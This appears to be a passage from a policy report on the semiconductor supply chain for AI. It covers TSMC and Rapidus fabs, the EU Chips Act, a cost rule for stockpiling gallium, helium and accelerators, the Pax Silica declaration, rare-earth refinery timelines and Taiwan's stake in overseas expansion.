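TSMC's Arizona plants also leave the world dependent on one company. A design error in a TSMC process or a cyberattack on its systems could affect plants on both sides of the Pacific. TSMC is considering a site in Texas and is in talks to use capacity at Terafab, a fab planned by Elon Musk's companies. But it insists on operating any plant involved, so neither project would create a second supplier.

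### Japan and Europe

TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, may matter more to AI than Japan's better-known national project, because TSMC already has the process, the customers and a working plant next door. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of 3 nm production there. The location limits the protection this fab offers, because Kumamoto also has strong earthquakes (one stopped a Sony sensor plant for weeks in 2016) and could come under attack in a war over Taiwan.

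Rapidus, founded in 2022 by a group of large Japanese companies, is trying to build a leading-edge foundry almost from nothing. It licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, made its first test transistors in Hokkaido in 2025, and aims for volume production in 2027. It plans to make about 6,000 wafers a month at first and 25,000 a month about a year later. At the higher rate, its output could equal about 9% of the wafers made by all the world's leading-edge fabs in 2025.

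The Japanese government has planned about ¥2.9 trillion of support for Rapidus, more than twice what it promised for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will gain an independent supplier with its own process, which TSMC's plants cannot provide. But foundries improve yields by running many wafers, and Rapidus will start with few customers. Even Intel and Samsung, with decades more experience, have struggled to win large orders, so Rapidus is unlikely to make many AI accelerators before 2030.

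Europe has spent most of its effort on other kinds of chips. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilize €43 billion and raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach that target, citing the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7%. Intel had already postponed a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered almost €10 billion, and it canceled the plant that July.

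The act's largest surviving project is a joint plant in Dresden owned by TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It should make up to 40,000 wafers a month at 12–28 nm for cars and industrial equipment. That will reduce Europe's dependence on Asia for these chips, but the plant won't make AI accelerators. After the Nexperia dispute, carmakers may consider a secure supply of these older chips the more urgent need.

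In September 2025, all 27 EU governments asked for a stronger EU Chips Act, including faster project approvals, and the Commission included a revision in its 2026 work program. The revised act could do more for AI by supporting ASML's suppliers and advanced packaging than by trying again to attract a leading-edge fab, partly because a fire at ASML would hurt every new plant described here.

Subsidies may also leave the world with too many plants. The risk is greatest for older chips, because China is adding capacity and TSMC sees weak demand for many common types. At the leading edge, TSMC's chairman expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he says it could dip. If AI spending fell, some new fabs would sit partly idle. Idle capacity wastes money in normal times but can help replace lost production when other plants are interrupted. Private companies have little reason to maintain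 it, so a government that wants spare capacity has to pay to build it and then to maintain it every year.

### Which inputs are worth storing

A buyer who uses the oldest material first can hold enough to last about as long as the material's shelf life. Gallium and germanium keep for decades, and neon in cylinders keeps for years. Glass cloth and helium gas stored in caverns also keep well, but liquid helium and insulating film do not. Refrigerated photoresist lasts roughly six months to a year.

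Another month of stock is worth holding if

*q* × *B* > *h*

where *q* is the yearly chance of an interruption long enough to use that month's stock, *B* is the loss that a dollar's worth of stock would prevent, and *h* is the yearly cost of holding it. Long interruptions are rarer than short ones, so *q* is lower for each extra month.

The following values are guesses, but the differences between them are large:

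| Input | Yearly holding cost per dollar | Loss prevented per dollar | Chance needed to justify storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $0.05 | $100 | 0.05% a year |
| Helium in a cavern | $0.10 | $100 | 0.1% a year |
| Finished AI accelerators | $0.33 | $2 | 17% a year |

The loss prevented per dollar is high for gallium because lacking a dollar's worth can delay a product worth thousands. It is low for an accelerator, which already contains most of the value that a shortage would threaten. A figure of $2 per dollar means that a chip would be worth three times its normal price during an interruption.

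Suppose an interruption has a 2% chance of starting each year and lasts 12 months on average. If the lengths of interruptions follow an exponential distribution, the chance of using the *K*th month of stock is about 2% × e^(−*K*/12). Under these assumptions, it makes sense to store about 44 months of gallium and no accelerators.

Buying three years of American gallium consumption, about 60 tons, would cost $120 million even at $2,000 a kilogram, which is far above the Chinese price. The same money would buy about 3,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. Buying three months of Nvidia's 2026 output would cost about $68 billion at B300 prices.

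Accelerators are expensive to hold mainly because they become outdated quickly. A B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic as an H100 from three years earlier and costs about 1.5 times as much. Performance per dollar has therefore risen about 32% a year, so a stored chip loses about a quarter of its value annually. Financing makes up most of the remaining holding cost.

A reserve of accelerators has a more basic problem. Minerals and gases are used up in production, but an installed accelerator keeps working after supplies stop. If companies held a permanent three-month reserve and always installed the oldest chips first, every chip would be installed three months late. The world's AI compute doubles about every nine months, so working capacity would be 21% lower than without the reserve (1 − 2^(−3/9)). If Taiwan then stopped production, installing the reserve would only raise capacity to what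 it would have been without one.

Governments that want computing power for an emergency would do better to sign contracts for priority use of commercial data centers. A small reserve still makes sense for replacing failed chips. Armed forces might also want some accelerators in protected storage, where they could survive an attack on a data center.

Companies and governments already hold some stocks. TSMC keeps safety stocks of special gases and buys helium and hydrogen from several regions, which helped it get through the shortage of Qatari helium. In February 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve with a $10 billion government loan and nearly $2 billion of private money. But it had sold its helium reserve in Texas to a private company in 2024, less than two years before the Qatari shutdown.

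Stocks also give governments more time before they have to make concessions. When China slowed rare-earth licenses in 2025, car plants closed within weeks. Manufacturers with a year's supply of magnets could have waited while their governments negotiated. But if governments all rush to fill their reserves during a shortage, they will raise prices and worsen the shortage. They should buy when supplies are plentiful, as they are during the present truce with China.

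### Pax Silica and other agreements

Few countries could afford to duplicate the whole supply chain, so the United States is trying to coordinate with its allies. Its main effort is Pax Silica, a declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

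In the declaration, members agree to reduce dependence on suppliers that might coerce them, protect sensitive technology and look for joint projects. The declaration is not binding and sets no production targets, deadlines or budgets. Governments could use it to coordinate subsidies so that they don't all fund the same kind of plant and neglect film or glass cloth. A chip plant takes years to build, so one year is too short to judge the declaration's effect on production.

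The declaration's limits were visible early. The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the first signatories, although both took part in the launch meeting and AI chips depend on them more than on any other countries. The United States is now close to passing the MATCH Act over strong Dutch objections, which will make coordination with the Netherlands harder. Qatar signed in January 2026, seven weeks before Iranian attacks stopped its helium production. Members could help each other find substitutes, but they could not use the declaration to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

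Agreements between two countries have produced more specific commitments. In October 2025 the United States and Australia each promised to invest at least $1 billion in mineral projects within six months. One project would recover gallium at an alumina refinery in Western Australia run by the American company Alcoa. It is designed to produce 100 tons a year, about five times American consumption.

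### When new refineries will help

| Project | Product | Planned start | Likely steady output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | Producing since 2025 | Already producing, in small amounts |
| Alcoa and partners, Australia | Gallium | End of 2026 | 2027–2028 |
| Iluka, Australia | Light and heavy rare earths | 2027 | 2028–2029 |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | Gallium and germanium | 2028 | 2029 |
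| MP Materials, United States | Magnets | 2028 | 2029–2030 |

The companies announced these start dates in 2025. The last column allows one or two years to fix early problems at each plant, but a longer delay would not be unusual.

MP Materials expects its new plant to bring its total magnet capacity to 10,000 tons a year. Judging by monthly figures, China exported about 57,000 tons of magnets a year before the 2025 controls. MP Materials could replace about a sixth of those exports if it could get enough dysprosium and terbium for heat-resistant magnets.

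To protect MP Materials from cheap Chinese competition, the US government has guaranteed the company a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. If the market price were $70, the government would pay the other $40, or $40 million for every 1,000 tons. The guarantee costs the government most when China lowers prices, which is also when private investors would be most likely to give up on the company's plant.

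Another American company, USA Rare Earth, received a non-binding letter of intent in January 2026 for $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity. By 2028, such projects could make the United States much safer from a gallium cutoff. For heavy rare earths and magnets, the early 2030s are more realistic, so stockpiles have to cover the years until then.

### Taiwan's side of the bargain

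TSMC's expansion abroad is smaller than its expansion at home. Over the next several years, the company plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six in other countries. If the plants are similar in size, about 70% of the new capacity will be in Taiwan.

TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production engineers have to work closely with the research teams there. It began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before it will make them in Arizona. The gap for 2 nm chips will probably be about four years. The company's chairman, C.C. Wei, plays down Arizona's and South Korea's attempts to build rival clusters (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*).

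Taiwan's government supports TSMC's foreign plants but wants to keep the best technology at home. Officials said in 2025 that processes used abroad should be two generations behind those used in Taiwan. In early 2026, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said it would be impossible to move 40% of Taiwan's chip production to the United States, a goal the American commerce secretary had mentioned. The opposition accuses the government of giving away the industry that protects the island.

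Taiwan also has reasons to want less of the chip industry. TSMC already uses about a tenth of the island's electricity, and it competes with other employers for engineers. An American scholar quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026) advises the island to keep resources for other industries while expanding chip production with trusted partners.

The security objection is partly right. Any plant that would keep American AI companies supplied during a war also reduces what the United States would lose by not defending Taiwan. The packaging plants in Arizona will reduce that loss more than the first fabs did, because they will let the fabs' chips reach customers without passing through Taiwan.

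But American dependence on Taiwan also gives Beijing leverage, since China could offer to let chips through a quarantine in return for political concessions. With a year or two of partial supply from Arizona, the United States could more easily refuse. The new plants therefore make Taiwan safer if American support for the island rests more on alliances and on preventing Chinese control of the region, because they make that support easier to sustain. If it rests mainly on chips, the plants weaken it.
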